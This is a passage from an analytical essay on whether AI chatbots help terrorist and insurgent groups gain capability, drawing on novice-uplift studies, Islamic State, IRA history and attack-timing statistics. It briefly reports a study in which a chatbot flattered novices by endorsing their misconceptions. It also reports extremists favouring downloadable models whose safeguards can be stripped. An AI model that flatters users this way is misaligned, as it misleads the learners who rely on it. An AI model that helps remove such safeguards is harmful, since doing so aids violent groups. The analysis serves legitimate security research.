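Beginners make matters worse by leaving out details the chatbot needs. In a University of Oxford study, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave people written medical scenarios and let them consult either a chatbot or any source they liked. The chatbots alone identified the relevant conditions in about 95 per cent of cases. People using them did so in barely a third, no better than the comparison group. Users often did not know what to tell the chatbot, and they struggled to separate good information from bad in its replies.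 The grandson with the cold bowl has the same difficulty, because he can only mention what he has noticed.

A chatbot that flatters its users can also confirm a beginner's mistakes. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025), novices worked on complex problems with two chatbots, one that tended to endorse their misconceptions and one that corrected them. Only the second significantly improved their results. Participants found the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71 per cent did not notice the flattery. This is a problem for using chatbots as teachers, since learners cannot tell from how helpful a chatbot seems whether it is teaching them well. The problem is partly one of design, because the corrective chatbot did help.

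Defenders of the substitution view have some good replies. Models have improved since the Oxford study, which used systems from 2024, and make fewer mistakes. Beginners are also less gullible than the objection implies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of novices with access to models tried to verify the answers in an experiment with biology tasks done on a computer. It suggests that the novices may have gained more from correcting errors than from explanations. Still, on many of the tests those novices did worse than the models alone, so they must sometimes have rejected a right answer or kept a wrong one.

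Defenders can also say that manuals and comrades make mistakes. A fighter who would otherwise have followed a badly copied document or a half-trained friend may be better off with a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten. This is the correct comparison, and lists of chatbot errors often omit it. The argument is much weaker when the alternative is a competent instructor, who can watch the learner and step in.

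A beginner can sometimes test a chatbot's answer by trying it, as a cook can test a recipe by making it. Where failure does little harm and is quick and easy to see, the beginner and the chatbot can correct each other's mistakes over several rounds, so being unable to judge an answer in advance hardly matters. The customer-support agents worked under roughly these conditions. With weapons, a fault may stay hidden until the moment of use, or its first sign may be the death of the person who could have reported it to the chatbot.

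The safest check on a chatbot's answer is an experienced person who notices when something looks wrong before anyone acts on it. A group with such a person can use a chatbot far better, but it also has the least need to learn from one.

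## The view that chatbots mostly help groups that already have expertise

Some analysts expect experienced groups to gain more from chatbots than beginners do, even though experienced groups have less to learn. On this view, a chatbot complements existing expertise, so its value to a group depends on the people it already has and on whether they have the time and a safe enough place to try things out.

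The potter's case shows how this could happen. Good advice about method took the beginner from 5 good pots in 100 attempts to 20. An experienced potter who succeeds four times in five when using the right method might, with an unfamiliar technique, be just as likely as the beginner to get the method wrong. The same advice would take that potter from 20 good pots to 80. Both would make four times as many good pots as before, but the expert would gain 60 and the beginner 15.

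Chatbot advice helps an expert only when the technique is new to them. Advice on a method a potter has used for years adds nothing, which is probably why the most experienced customer-support agents gained so little from their AI assistant. The view is therefore most plausible for groups attempting something slightly beyond what they can already do.

### Absorptive capacity

The theory behind this view comes from research on companies. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used that term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on the firm's existing knowledge of related subjects. A firm that has never employed a chemist may not notice that a published discovery in chemistry matters to its business, or know how to use it.

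Part of their argument is that individuals remember new things by linking them to what they already know. In one experiment they cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. A brief introduction to the basics is not enough, however. The psychologist Harry Harlow's work suggested that learners who stop practising one type of problem before mastering it carry little over to the next.

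An organisation's capacity is more than the sum of its members' capacities. Many firms rely on a "gatekeeper" who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues, but the colleagues need some background to understand the explanations. Hiring an expert does not solve the problem at once either, because newcomers have to learn, mostly on the job, how the firm works and who in it knows what.

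A member of an armed group who uses a chatbot is in much the same position as a gatekeeper. Suppose the chatbot explains how to repair a truck engine to the one member who reads English well. That member has to explain the repair to whoever will do it, and that person has to recognise the parts. A group with a trained mechanic and a workshop might use the answer the same afternoon, while a group with neither might not know what to ask. The chatbot can reduce the language problem by answering in the mechanic's own language, but the group still needs a mechanic.

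*Technology Acquisition by Terrorist Groups* (Jackson, 2001) had already borrowed from business research in this way, using studies of how firms adopt technology to analyse terrorist organisations. The approach is still risky. Even for firms, Cohen and Levinthal inferred the importance of absorptive capacity indirectly, from how research spending responded to the difficulty of learning from outside. Armed groups publish no such figures, and outsiders mostly learn what a group knew from what it managed to do. Inferring a group's capacity from its successes and then using that capacity to explain them is circular.

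### How Islamic State took up earlier technologies

Islamic State's record over many years is a better test of the idea. Broekaert and Clarke examine it in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a paper for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. They dispute the assumption that violent extremists always adopt new technology quickly and well. They describe four phases of adoption: flawed early experiments, gradual refinement, a breakthrough with a sharp rise in effective use, and then a contest in which the group and the authorities adapt to each other.

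In the mid-2010s, Islamic State made its vehicle bombs increasingly lethal through trial and error. Their quality and lethality fell towards the end of the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2017. Broekaert and Clarke attribute this mainly to the deaths of many of the group's skilled engineers, whose know-how it could not quickly replace. The decline is good evidence that individual members held much of the knowledge, but weaker evidence of how much each engineer mattered, since a besieged force also loses workshops, supplies and time for testing.

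Today's chatbots did not exist in 2017, so nobody can say whether one would have slowed the decline. A chatbot might have preserved whatever the engineers could have put into words, but people without the engineers' practice would still have had to do the work under bombardment.

Islamic State also built a drone programme without a state sponsor. Many analysts had dismissed early warnings about militants using drones. One of them, Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, quoted by Broekaert and Clarke, explained that they had imagined militants trying to copy large American military drones, which American air power would easily destroy. Islamic State adapted small drones instead. The group could not absorb the most advanced version of the technology, as the analysts expected, but they were wrong to dismiss the warnings for that reason.

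To study the group's use of AI, Broekaert and Clarke read its propaganda and searched the open channels of its supporters' main chat server in five languages. They found that supporters had been making images with AI since about 2023. As with earlier technologies, supporters experimented first and official approval came later. In June 2025 the magazine of the group's Afghan branch declared the use of AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the declaration but kept the rest of the article. Broekaert and Clarke thought the article's advice was amateurish.

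Some supporters also discussed using chatbots for weapons and cyber-attacks. They mostly proposed ideas, and the pair found much less evidence that anyone had carried them out. The complement view would predict this of enthusiasts with no workshop or teacher. But talk is also to be expected on a semi-public chat server, and anyone with real results had good reason to keep them elsewhere. The pair did not read private chats and could not tell whether any of the ideas had worked. They add that the small number of known plots involving chatbots reflects how little researchers can see, and does not show that such plots are absent.

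Parts of their forecast fit poorly with the idea that only experienced groups benefit. They think it almost certain that more people inspired but not organised by Islamic State will ask chatbots for personalised advice. They also expect chatbots to take over some of the work of the group's "virtual planners", members who coach distant sympathisers online. This seems plausible because virtual planners coach only by message, so a chatbot can replace them more easily than it can replace an instructor in a camp.

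### Surprises and downloadable models

One of Broekaert and Clarke's further reservations about their own moderate conclusion is that a forecast based on past behaviour will miss a break with it. They use Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term "black swan" for an event that nothing in past experience pointed to, that has extreme effects, and that people explain afterwards as if it had been predictable. Their example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. They add "gray swans", unlikely events that analysts can at least imagine, such as a cell launching dozens of attack drones at once. The concept of absorptive capacity is little help here. It suggests that groups usually improve in small steps from what they know, but a rare exception could do more harm than all those steps combined.

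Their other reservation is about downloadable models, which Hadley also warned about and whose safeguards users can remove. By April 2026, Islamic State supporters on the server were recommending these models for their privacy. The pair doubt that terrorists will mind that the models are weaker, and they quote the analyst Brian Fishman's view that weaker models are good enough for many separate tasks.

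Private models might favour skilled groups, because setting one up takes some technical ability. That advantage is probably temporary, since Broekaert and Clarke note that people without technical training are increasingly able to customise these models. Political scientist Jacob Shapiro has argued that time militants spend on secrecy leaves them less time for planning. A private model could save some of that time by reducing their need to contact one another, which may matter more to a small cell in hiding than to an insurgency that controls territory.

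### What CSIS expects

In a July 2026 brief for CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian make a similar forecast on different grounds. They base it on terrorist groups' record as cautious organisations with few resources. They expect AI to lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning without transforming terrorism overnight, and to make governments better at surveillance and predicting threats.

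Byman and Subrahmanian think AI will make it far easier for small, poorly resourced networks to spread their influence and keep themselves going. This seems to conflict with the view that chatbots mostly help groups that already have expertise, but both claims can be true if they concern different kinds of work. A model can do the whole job of a translator or designer for a network that lacks one, because the product is words and pictures, but it can't do the whole job of handling a weapon. Chatbots might therefore substitute for human skill in translation and design, and complement it in physical tasks.

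If AI helps organisations that already have expertise most, it should help intelligence agencies more than the groups they pursue, because the agencies have trained analysts, large stores of data and no need to hide. It is unclear how much of that advantage reaches the places where most terrorist violence happens, since many of those states have weak police forces.

The brief is a forecast. Byman and Subrahmanian call for regular reappraisal, and the need for one arose almost at once. According to Ingram's *The Handler Was the App*, Antonia Juelich's study of Boko Haram came out on 10 July, the same day as the brief, so they probably wrote without the most relevant field evidence.

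In a reply that Asia Times republished, Sara Harmouch, a terrorism researcher at George Washington University, found the brief convincing but thought it left out how differently groups think about AI. Islamic State's networks move fast and want immediate, visible effects. Al-Qaeda's are more deliberate, and in 2025 one outlet sympathetic to it published translations of Western essays on whether AI changes the nature of war. If Harmouch is right, expertise alone will not predict who benefits, because two groups with equally good engineers could gain very different amounts from AI.

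Harmouch also mentions a car bombing in Delhi that killed 11 people in November 2025. Indian investigators allege that the cell responsible employed an engineer who used YouTube and ChatGPT for research. If the allegation is true, the person consulting the chatbot had technical training, which fits this view. A single case cannot show whether a cell without an engineer would have failed, or whether the engineer needed the chatbot.

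### Three predictions that separate the views

The three views make different predictions about who gains, and about what happens to the distance between skilled groups and unskilled ones.

| View | Established groups with trainers | Isolated novices | Gap between strong and weak groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice cannot be replaced | Small gain | Small gain | Little change |
| Chatbots shorten the learning | Moderate gain | Largest gain | Narrows |
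| Chatbots mostly help those with expertise | Largest gain | Small gain | Widens |

Boko Haram seems to fit the prediction that chatbots mostly help groups with existing expertise. Juelich describes it as highly adaptable, as ASIS International reported, and it had AI units and foreign instructors. But she studied one insurgency, and without a weaker group for comparison, nobody can tell whether its experience explains its use of AI. Researchers are also more likely to learn about AI use in a large organisation, because it has more former members to interview.

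Ryan Brobst's article in Breaking Defense makes the opposite prediction about isolated novices. He warns AI companies that easier access to public information may especially help lone attackers and small cells, who have no larger organisation to ask. The disagreement is partly about measurement. A lone novice and a skilled group might both quadruple their chances, as the two potters did, so reporting only that increase could support either side. Even a tiny gain for each novice may matter if very many try.

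The prediction that the gap will widen draws on what Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may not notice when the field becomes important, and catching up then takes more investment. This danger seems small with chatbots, because a group that ignored them in 2024 can start with a better one today and has lost little. Losing its mechanics and instructors would set it back much further.

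Weaker groups can also get expertise from other groups. A RAND Corporation study, reported by EHS Today, found that groups from the Middle East, Colombia, Indonesia and the United Kingdom had traded destructive technologies, usually to the benefit of both the group teaching and the group learning. If such exchanges are common, chatbots may widen the gap mainly between groups with allies and groups without them.

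### Could a chatbot teach the basics?

The argument so far treats a group's existing knowledge as fixed, at least for a while, but a good enough tutor could add to it. Someone who does not understand an answer can ask the chatbot to explain the ideas behind it, and keep asking until the chatbot reaches something familiar and can build up from there.

Cohen and Levinthal's own theory is consistent with this objection. They argued that prior expertise matters more when outside knowledge is complex and poorly matched to a firm's needs. In the extreme case, where anyone can absorb the knowledge without special training, a firm's own research adds nothing to its ability to learn. By this reasoning, a group's existing expertise should matter less the better a chatbot fits its explanation to the person asking.

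There are several reasons to doubt that chatbots have gone that far. If Harlow was right, learners still have to practise the basics until they have mastered them, and many people would rather be given an answer than learn how to work it out. A chatbot may also teach one member of a group well but leave the others unable to follow. The time needed to practise could favour either groups or individuals, since an established group can release a member from fighting to study, while a person acting alone may have plenty of spare time.

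A long trial in a harmless trade could help settle whether this view is right. Researchers could randomly assign beginners to learn engine repair for several months from a chatbot, a human teacher or a manual, then take the chatbot away and give everyone an unfamiliar engine with new documentation. If the chatbot's students did about as well as the teacher's, the chatbot would have given them the base knowledge that, on this view, they lack. Including experienced mechanics would show whether their lead over the beginners shrinks.

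A short test in which novices can use the chatbot throughout cannot show whether they have learned the skill, because they may be copying its answers. The customer-support study is better evidence because agents kept some of their gains when the software broke down, but those agents already had jobs, colleagues and managers.

Strong evidence against this view would be an armed group with no experienced members that became competent after taking up chatbots, without recruiting an expert or receiving an outside trainer. One well-documented example would weaken the view more than a dozen successes by veteran groups would strengthen it. Such an example would be hard to find because inexperienced groups often collapse early and leave few former members to interview.

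## How armed groups learned before chatbots, and whether know-how was the obstacle

A chatbot will make little difference to an armed group whose main difficulty is finding weapons, avoiding arrest or persuading its commanders to try something new. Much of the argument about chatbots assumes instead that armed groups are short of know-how. Some groups became much more capable before chatbots existed, and historians and statisticians have tried to work out how.

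### Learning as an organisation

Brian Jackson applied business research to terrorist technology in a 2001 paper and later led RAND's *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), which covered five cases: the Provisional IRA, Lebanon's Hizballah, the South-East Asian network Jemaah Islamiyah, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the radical environmental movement. His team read the published literature on each and interviewed police and intelligence officers who had dealt with them.

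Jackson's team divide organisational learning into four processes. A group acquires knowledge from outside, through a manual, an ally or a hired expert, or produces it inside through experiment and experience. It interprets that knowledge by judging whether a tactic is working, whether it could manage a new one, and whether an old habit has stopped being useful. It distributes the knowledge to the members who can use it. It also stores the knowledge for later use, which may be in members' memories, in manuals or in the way the group divides up its work.

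The processes can happen in any order, and sometimes a group can skip one. Members who use a weapon badly can often see their mistake and correct it without telling anybody. If the weapon itself is at fault, whoever makes it has to find out.

A chatbot most obviously helps a group acquire knowledge. It may also help members interpret what they learn, if they can describe what went wrong. It is also a store of public knowledge that remains available after members are arrested. But it does not hold the group's own lessons unless someone has typed them in, and it cannot make one cell share what it has learned with another.

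RAND counts a change as learning only if it is intentional, lasts, and benefits the group. In *Terrorist Learning*, Louise Kettle and Andrew Mumford object that outsiders seldom know a group's goals well enough to judge what benefits it, and that people learn wrong lessons as well as right ones. They define terrorist learning more loosely, as "the acquisition of knowledge to inform terrorist related activities in the future". On this definition, a group that absorbs a chatbot's bad advice has learned something. A researcher using RAND's definition could miss that group and so overestimate how much chatbots help.

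Kettle and Mumford also have four stages, which they call identification, distribution, implementation and retention. They merge acquiring and interpreting into one stage because they think nobody can separate or measure interpretation. That seems a loss for studying chatbots, since a beginner can easily acquire an answer and still be unable to judge it. Their decision to make implementation its own stage is more useful, because it allows for a group that knows how to do something but lacks the money, materials or nerve to do it.

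They add that individuals, informal circles of friends and whole generations learn, as well as organisations, and that these learners overlap. Seán Mac Stíofáin, later the IRA's chief of staff, spent part of the 1950s in a London prison with guerrillas from Cyprus and set out to learn all he could from them. In the 1980s a commander of the Tamil Tigers, who fought the Sri Lankan state for decades, told the travel writer William Dalrymple that their camps showed war films three times a week, that attendance was compulsory, and that the fighters often consulted *Rambo* before planning an ambush. The commander said that none of them was a trained soldier.

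The Tigers became one of the most inventive insurgencies of their time, but Hollywood doesn't deserve the credit. They also reportedly reviewed each operation to work out why it had succeeded or failed. A group that examines its own results can start from poor information and improve on it, so the quality of its first source may matter less than what it does afterwards.

### The Provisional IRA

The Provisional IRA fought British rule in Northern Ireland from 1969 until its ceasefires in the 1990s, and RAND uses it as the main example of a group that learned well. Early in the campaign, the security forces strengthened their bases, which made the group's usual weapons less effective against them. The IRA decided to make its own mortars and reportedly found plans in military reference books.

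Plans were the easier part of the Provisional IRA's mortar programme. Early versions killed civilians and some of the members who fired them. The group's engineers watched how each version performed, changed the design and tried again, while some cells specialised in using the weapon. The group eventually used mortars in some of its best-known attacks, including one in 1985 that killed nine police officers at Newry and another on the prime minister's residence in Downing Street.

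The group in this case had codified knowledge almost from the beginning but still needed years to turn it into a dependable capability. Armies had used mortars for generations, so much of what its engineers lacked was relational tacit knowledge, which somebody could in principle have told them. People who expect chatbots to shorten learning have this kind of gap in mind. But we cannot tell from the record how many of the failures came from missing facts and how many from lack of practice or poor workshops.

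The Provisional IRA had separate departments for engineering, training and intelligence, and its specialists learned mostly from their own results rather than from any single teacher. Officials told RAND that the group had learned to use more than 30 kinds of weapon over its career. Members attended training courses and reviewed operations afterwards. Its handbook for recruits, the Green Book, put some of the lessons in writing. Judging by the passages that Kettle and Mumford quote in *Terrorist Learning*, a good part of it concerned history, politics and staying out of trouble, for example by not talking while drinking. During the Irish War of Independence, an earlier generation of the IRA had used its newspaper in a similar way, running articles on military education for volunteers who had none. Mumford describes the newspaper as a primitive distance-learning course.

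Two arrests show that the group had retained some kinds of know-how better than others. In 1987 the authorities captured Gabriel Cleary, its director of engineering, during a failed attempt to import arms. The organisation went on introducing better mortars during Cleary's five years in prison, so other members must have known most of what Cleary knew. An American engineer who was developing an anti-aircraft missile for the group was harder to replace. Police traced and arrested the engineer before the work was finished, and the group lost the early results. By 1987 many people had worked on mortars for years, whereas the missile was new and depended heavily on one expert. A chatbot would have been a poor substitute for the missile engineer because, as Collins and Thorne argue, models are weakest on know-how that few people have and nobody has published.

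In the early years of this learning, the IRA's own bombs killed more of its members than the British Army did. At a 2015 British Academy conference that Mumford organised, Paul Gill of University College London argued that worries about members' safety held back the group's inventiveness. If so, the IRA may have passed over some ideas because testing them was too dangerous, whether or not it knew enough to try. A chatbot that made experiments safer, or only made them seem safer, might then have led to more of them.

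Learning also made the group less secure, because members had to meet to teach one another. After the security forces infiltrated it, the Provisional IRA reorganised into small cells whose members were supposed to have little contact with other cells. RAND describes the change as incomplete. Members kept meeting and moving between cells because some know-how could only be passed on in person. Members can consult a chatbot without meeting, and for a hunted organisation that may matter more than the quality of the chatbot's answers. A chatbot would not have removed the need to meet altogether, because the know-how that kept members meeting was the kind they found hard to put in writing.

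Some parts of the organisation learned better than others. The South Armagh brigade, on the border with the Irish Republic, had unusually stable membership. It made fewer mistakes and suffered fewer arrests than any other brigade, and it often introduced new weapons and tactics. All the brigades could draw on the same engineers, so access to information probably does not explain the difference. The RAND team point to the years its members had spent working together. They also found that some local leaders encouraged experiment more than others, and that the central leadership tended to excuse failed attempts rather than punish them. The border may have helped as well, since it put another state's territory within walking distance. Nobody can separate these influences in a single case, but a better manual would not have changed any of them.

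The group had to learn to make weapons because it had few contacts in the international arms trade, and gifts from Libya and American sympathisers only partly made up for this. Hizballah faced similar technical problems but solved some of them without learning anything, because its state sponsors sent better equipment. The RAND team note that this left Hizballah free to spend its effort on learning other things. Know-how and supplies could therefore partly substitute for each other.

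Sponsors were not always good teachers, however. Iran and Syria gave Hizballah anti-tank missiles in the late 1990s and trained its fighters to use them. The instructors were competent and taught in person, but they taught the doctrine of regular armies, which did not suit small units in hiding, so Hizballah had to work out its own methods. Chatbots could easily give similarly unsuitable advice, because armies have published far more than guerrillas about how to use their weapons.

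### Islamic State's vehicle bombs

Islamic State built up its vehicle-bomb programme in the mid-2010s, when it governed large cities and could run workshops and recruit openly. According to Mumford's account of the 2015 conference, the group made particular efforts to attract doctors and engineers for skilled roles. In Jackson's terms, it acquired much of its knowledge by recruiting people who had learned their professions elsewhere.

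Much of the rest came from trial and error, and each trial that used a suicide driver also killed the person who knew most about what had happened. RAND notes more generally that suicide attackers cannot bring their experience back, so a group that relies on them needs another way to learn from each attack. Islamic State could absorb these losses while it had territory and plenty of volunteers.

The Provisional IRA kept its mortar programme going without Cleary, while Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse after the deaths of engineers that Broekaert and Clarke describe. The speed of the losses may explain much of the difference. When the IRA lost Cleary, others were still working and could train replacements, but Islamic State lost many experts close together. A group can lose members slowly and keep the know-how they held if the survivors have time to teach, but they have very little time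 during a siege.

Both organisations had somewhere to experiment. Across its five cases, RAND found a divide between groups that had enough of a refuge to experiment away from direct pressure and groups that did not. The Provisional IRA, Hizballah and Aum Shinrikyo had such a refuge, but Aum's weapons programmes still largely failed, so a refuge was not sufficient. It may have been close to necessary for learning anything difficult. If so, a small cell with nowhere to practise may struggle to make up for that with a chatbot.

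### What the timing of attacks can reveal

Case histories of this kind exaggerate how well armed groups learn, because researchers choose notable groups to write about. RAND picked its five partly for their reputation for innovation. Statistical studies cover many more groups, including less notable ones, but provide almost no information about what happened inside them.

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, counted the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in each province of Afghanistan and Iraq. They then measured the gaps between those days and fitted a progress curve, a formula that engineers use to describe how production speeds up with practice:

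τₙ = τ₁n^(−b)

Here τ₁ is the first gap in days, τₙ is the *n*th gap, and *b* sets how quickly the gaps shrink. If *b* is zero the gaps stay the same, and if it is negative they grow. The value of *b* varied widely around 0.5 across the provinces.

Provinces with a longer first gap tended to speed up more. The fitted relation was *b* = 0.91 log₁₀τ₁ − 1.25, which let the researchers predict later gaps from the first one alone. Even their worst prediction for an Afghan province had the right order of magnitude. If the relation held exactly, every province would reach a gap of about 24 days at around the 13th gap, regardless of the length of its first. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because a province whose first gap happens to be unusually long will seem to speed up afterwards even if its fighters learn nothing.

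The paper explains such a curve as a race between the insurgents and the army, although Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* reported the results as insurgents getting better at their work. The explanation is named after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Suppose that after each fatal day the insurgents' lead over the army grows or shrinks by one step at random, with equal odds. After *n* fatal days, the typical distance from the starting point is about √*n*. If the rate of fatal attacks rises in proportion to the lead, the gaps between fatal days shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, which is the formula with *b* = 0.5. If the army never adapts, the lead grows at every step and *b* is 1, while *b* stays near zero if the army matches every move.

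On this account, insurgents could learn a great deal without gaining an advantage, because their opponents were learning too. In Iraq, the gaps between fatal days began to lengthen around the time of the American troop surge of 2007. The insurgents had presumably not forgotten how to fight, although the surge may have killed or captured many who knew how. The model covers only places where insurgents had some success, because about half the provinces had too few fatal days to produce a curve.

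*The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) found a similar acceleration in a much broader database, which attributed 10,335 attacks between 1968 and 2008 to 910 organisations. The median gap after an organisation's first attack was 124 days. By the 12th attack it was 35 days, and by the 25th it was 21. Groups that reached a 12th attack took a median of 4.4 years to get there from their first.

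They attribute the pattern to the organisation's growth. In their model, each cell needs a fixed time to prepare an attack and never gets faster. Attacks bring publicity, publicity brings recruits, and recruits form new cells that work in parallel with the old ones. The organisation therefore attacks more and more often, even though no cell has learned anything. In their simulation, the gaps between attacks shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. Fitting the real data gave an exponent of 1.0, give or take 0.1, which matches.

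Membership figures roughly support the idea. Experts had estimated the maximum size of many groups to the nearest order of magnitude. Among the 80 groups with usable data, the larger ones had shorter gaps between deadly attacks. Al-Qaeda in Iraq attacked frequently from the start, but it had already operated under another name and was large when it took the new one.

More experienced groups did not kill more people per attack. Groups' first deadly attacks killed an average of 6.7 people, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 killed an average of 5.1. Experienced groups killed more people in total because they attacked more often.

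Together, the findings weigh against the view that know-how was the main obstacle. If it had been, experienced groups should have become more lethal with each attack, and recruitment alone should have struggled to explain the acceleration. Clauset and Gleditsch conclude that learning plays a lesser role, reasoning that it would add to the effect of growth and push the exponent above 1.

That last step is uncertain because it assumes that each attack brings in roughly the same number of new fighters throughout a group's life, and the database has no year-by-year membership figures to check this. If recruitment tails off as a group ages, growth alone would give an exponent below 1, and learning could account for the difference. The three medians also imply a smaller exponent than the headline figure of 1.0, since a fall from 124 days to 35 by the 12th attack corresponds to about 0.5. The headline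 figure comes from a model of the full spread of gaps, which allows for the database's inability to record gaps shorter than a day. The groups that reached a 25th attack are also the ones that survived, so some of the acceleration may only mean that slow groups dropped out.

The death toll may also have stayed flat because many groups did not want to kill as many people as they could. The Green Book told IRA members that their main concern in choosing tactics should be for friends, relatives and neighbours, and a group can lose supporters if an attack kills too many of the wrong people. A group might use its growing skill to kill fewer bystanders, and the average would not show this.

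Such databases also seldom record plans that members abandoned or never got to work. A group that learns to complete six plans in ten instead of three will appear to attack twice as often, just as it would if its membership had doubled.

### Why one late reading proves little

Three imaginary groups that all follow Johnson's formula illustrate the problem. The first has an opening gap of 100 days and *b* = 0.5. The second has some advantage, such as good instructions, that halves its opening gap to 50 days, but it then improves at the same rate as the first. The third has the same opening gap as the first but learns faster from each attempt, with *b* = 0.75.

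| Invented group | 1st gap | 4th gap | 16th gap | 64th gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 days | 50 days | 25 days | 12.5 days |
| Better start | 50 days | 25 days | 12.5 days | about 6 days |
| Faster learning | 100 days | about 35 days | 12.5 days | about 4 days |

At the 16th gap the second and third groups look identical, so an analyst who compared them with the first group then could tell that something had improved but not what. At the 4th gap the group with the better start is well ahead, with a gap of 25 days against about 35 for the faster learner. By the 64th the faster learner has overtaken it.

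A chatbot that only provides information might give a group a better start, while one that helps it understand its failures might speed up its learning, which is more dangerous in a long campaign. Telling the two effects apart would take a series of early and late readings from the same group, and real gaps are far more irregular than these.

Even with a complete run, the timing of attacks cannot by itself distinguish better instructions from more members. If a group doubled its membership before its first attack and learned nothing, every gap would halve, as in the second row of the table. Clauset made a similar point about an earlier model from Johnson's group, saying in Scientific American's *Modellers claim wars are predictable* that a pattern in human behaviour has "almost always several equally plausible explanations". This applies to his own model too, though it does make a prediction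 about membership that researchers can check.

Clauset and Gleditsch thought that terrorism was hard to mass-produce because people have to conceive and plan each attack for a particular target and place. They expected cyber-attacks to remain hard to scale "without advances in general artificial intelligence", and some of those advances have since arrived. Their point about labour mostly still holds for physical attacks, because a chatbot can do some of the planning but none of the carrying, driving or keeping watch.

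### The other obstacles

Johnson and colleagues name three things that probably limited how often insurgents could attack: the availability of troop convoys to target, the availability of materials, and local sympathy. None of these is technical know-how. Better advice might help a group manage with the materials it can get, as the Provisional IRA's engineers did when they made their own weapons, but it cannot increase the number of convoys to attack.

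Money matters too, partly because learning is expensive. The RAND team observe that many organisations hesitate to commit people and funds to anything except direct operations. The Tamil Tigers were an exception and reportedly put up to 40 per cent of their war budget into gathering intelligence. Most of that would have paid for facts about particular bases, routes and people, which a chatbot trained on public text is unlikely to know. Aum Shinrikyo also spent heavily on its weapons programmes, so money was not enough either.

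Police pressure shaped what groups attempted more than money did. In research summarised by Mumford, Raffaello Pantucci studied 22 plots in Britain and found that surveillance had made it harder for al-Qaeda's leaders to communicate with local cells, which became more independent. The cells also shifted from explosives towards knives. This looks like a loss of capability. The cells had lost their teachers, whom a chatbot might partly replace, but they had also lost the chance to prepare anything elaborate without attracting attention, and either loss could explain the move to knives.

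When Irish police captured the IRA leader Seamus Twomey in 1977, they found a report on the organisation's problems, quoted in *The Green Book* on CAIN, an online archive on the Northern Ireland conflict. The report's main complaint was that detention for three or seven days was "breaking volunteers". It argued for reform, which was a reason to dwell on the problems reform would fix, but it is still striking that the IRA's own assessment put interrogation ahead of weapons. Know-how was also part of the obstacle, because the report blamed the organisation for not preparing volunteers psychologically to resist. People seldom acquire that kind of mental toughness from reading.

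Distrust slows learning by stopping people from talking. Patrizio Peci, a leader of Italy's Red Brigades, recalled that while the organisation was small its members discussed everything, down to what clothes to wear in the street, and studied the mistakes that had led to comrades' arrests. As it grew and split into compartments, these discussions stopped and members did more or less as they pleased. They still had the knowledge but could no longer share it across the group. A chatbot would have given each compartment another source of general advice, but not an explanation of why comrades had been arrested.

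Some groups did not want new methods, so they would have had little reason to ask a chatbot for them. RAND lists a few that it considers poor learners. The Free Papua Movement, which seeks independence from Indonesia, did not pursue more threatening technologies, partly because of its goals and ideology. Black Star, in Greece, kept to two simple tactics and showed neither the interest nor the ability to go further. The radical environmental movement chose simple tactics on purpose, so that new sympathisers could take part without training.

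The same list contains the Tupac Katari Guerrilla Army, a Bolivian group of about 100 members that was active for two years. RAND says the group never learned what it needed to carry on after police captured its leaders, but the captures themselves could equally explain its collapse. If researchers count every early collapse as a failure to learn, know-how will seem to be the obstacle everywhere, and the claim will explain nothing. RAND did not study these groups in detail. A fair test would compare groups that faced similar pressure but differed in what they knew.

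Technical knowledge may even have been among the easier things for militants to share. Rashmi Singh of the University of St Andrews told the 2015 conference that jihadist groups had found technical expertise easier to exchange than the religious and political ideas behind the struggle. The Provisional IRA trained members of ETA in Spain, the FARC in Colombia and the armed wing of the African National Congress. In 2015 a senior police officer in Northern Ireland warned that dissident republicans, who had rejected the peace settlement, were using the Internet to study methods from the Taliban and Islamic State. The warning was about what they were studying, not whether they could use it.

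Fewer than a quarter of the organisations in Clauset and Gleditsch's database carried out more than ten attacks. Some of the rest were still young when the data ended, and others may have given up violence, quarrelled among themselves or fallen to the police. Groups that disappear this early seldom reach the point where technical skill limits them. The Provisional IRA of the early 1970s was unusual in having a steady supply of recruits, a refuge across the border and a settled wish for weapons it could not buy. It had the plans but nobody who could explain why its attempts kept failing. A reliable chatbot would probably have mattered more to it than to any other group in these histories.

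## Failed and fatal attempts by amateurs, and what they lacked

The Provisional IRA failed so often, and for so long, that historians can compare its members' memoirs with its enemies' reports, but most amateurs leave little more than a police file. Amateurs' failures are still relevant to the argument about chatbots, because the two sides predict different causes. If chatbots can shorten the learning, many amateurs should have failed because they lacked information that someone could have told them. If practice cannot be replaced, they should mostly have known what to do but been unable to do it.

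### Killed by their own bombs

On 6 March 1970, members of the Weather Underground, a radical left-wing group, were assembling a bomb in a house in Greenwich Village, New York, when it went off by accident and killed three of them (CBS News, *Almanac*, 2016). The historian David Garrow, in *When Domestic Terrorism Raged* (2015), calls Terry Robbins, who was to assemble the bomb, an amateur. Atlas Obscura's *The Weathermen Townhouse Explosion* attributes the explosion to the cell's inexperience.

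"Inexperience" is a vague explanation, because Robbins may not have known some fact, or may have known it but lacked the practice to act on it. Temperament may also have played a part. The publisher's summary of *Flying Close to the Sun*, the memoir of Cathy Wilkerson, who escaped from the house, mentions "the incompetence and the egos" in the movement. The group went on bombing for several years without another accident of this kind, so the survivors evidently acquired whatever Robbins had lacked.

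Many more cases come from Northern Ireland. The Independent's *Terrorists killed by their own devices* (1996) reported that around 120 IRA members had died in premature explosions and accidental shootings. The Irish Examiner's *IRA killed 1,706 in Troubles*, using figures from the CAIN archive, reported 276 IRA deaths in the whole conflict. If both numbers are about right, accidents caused roughly two in five of the IRA's deaths.

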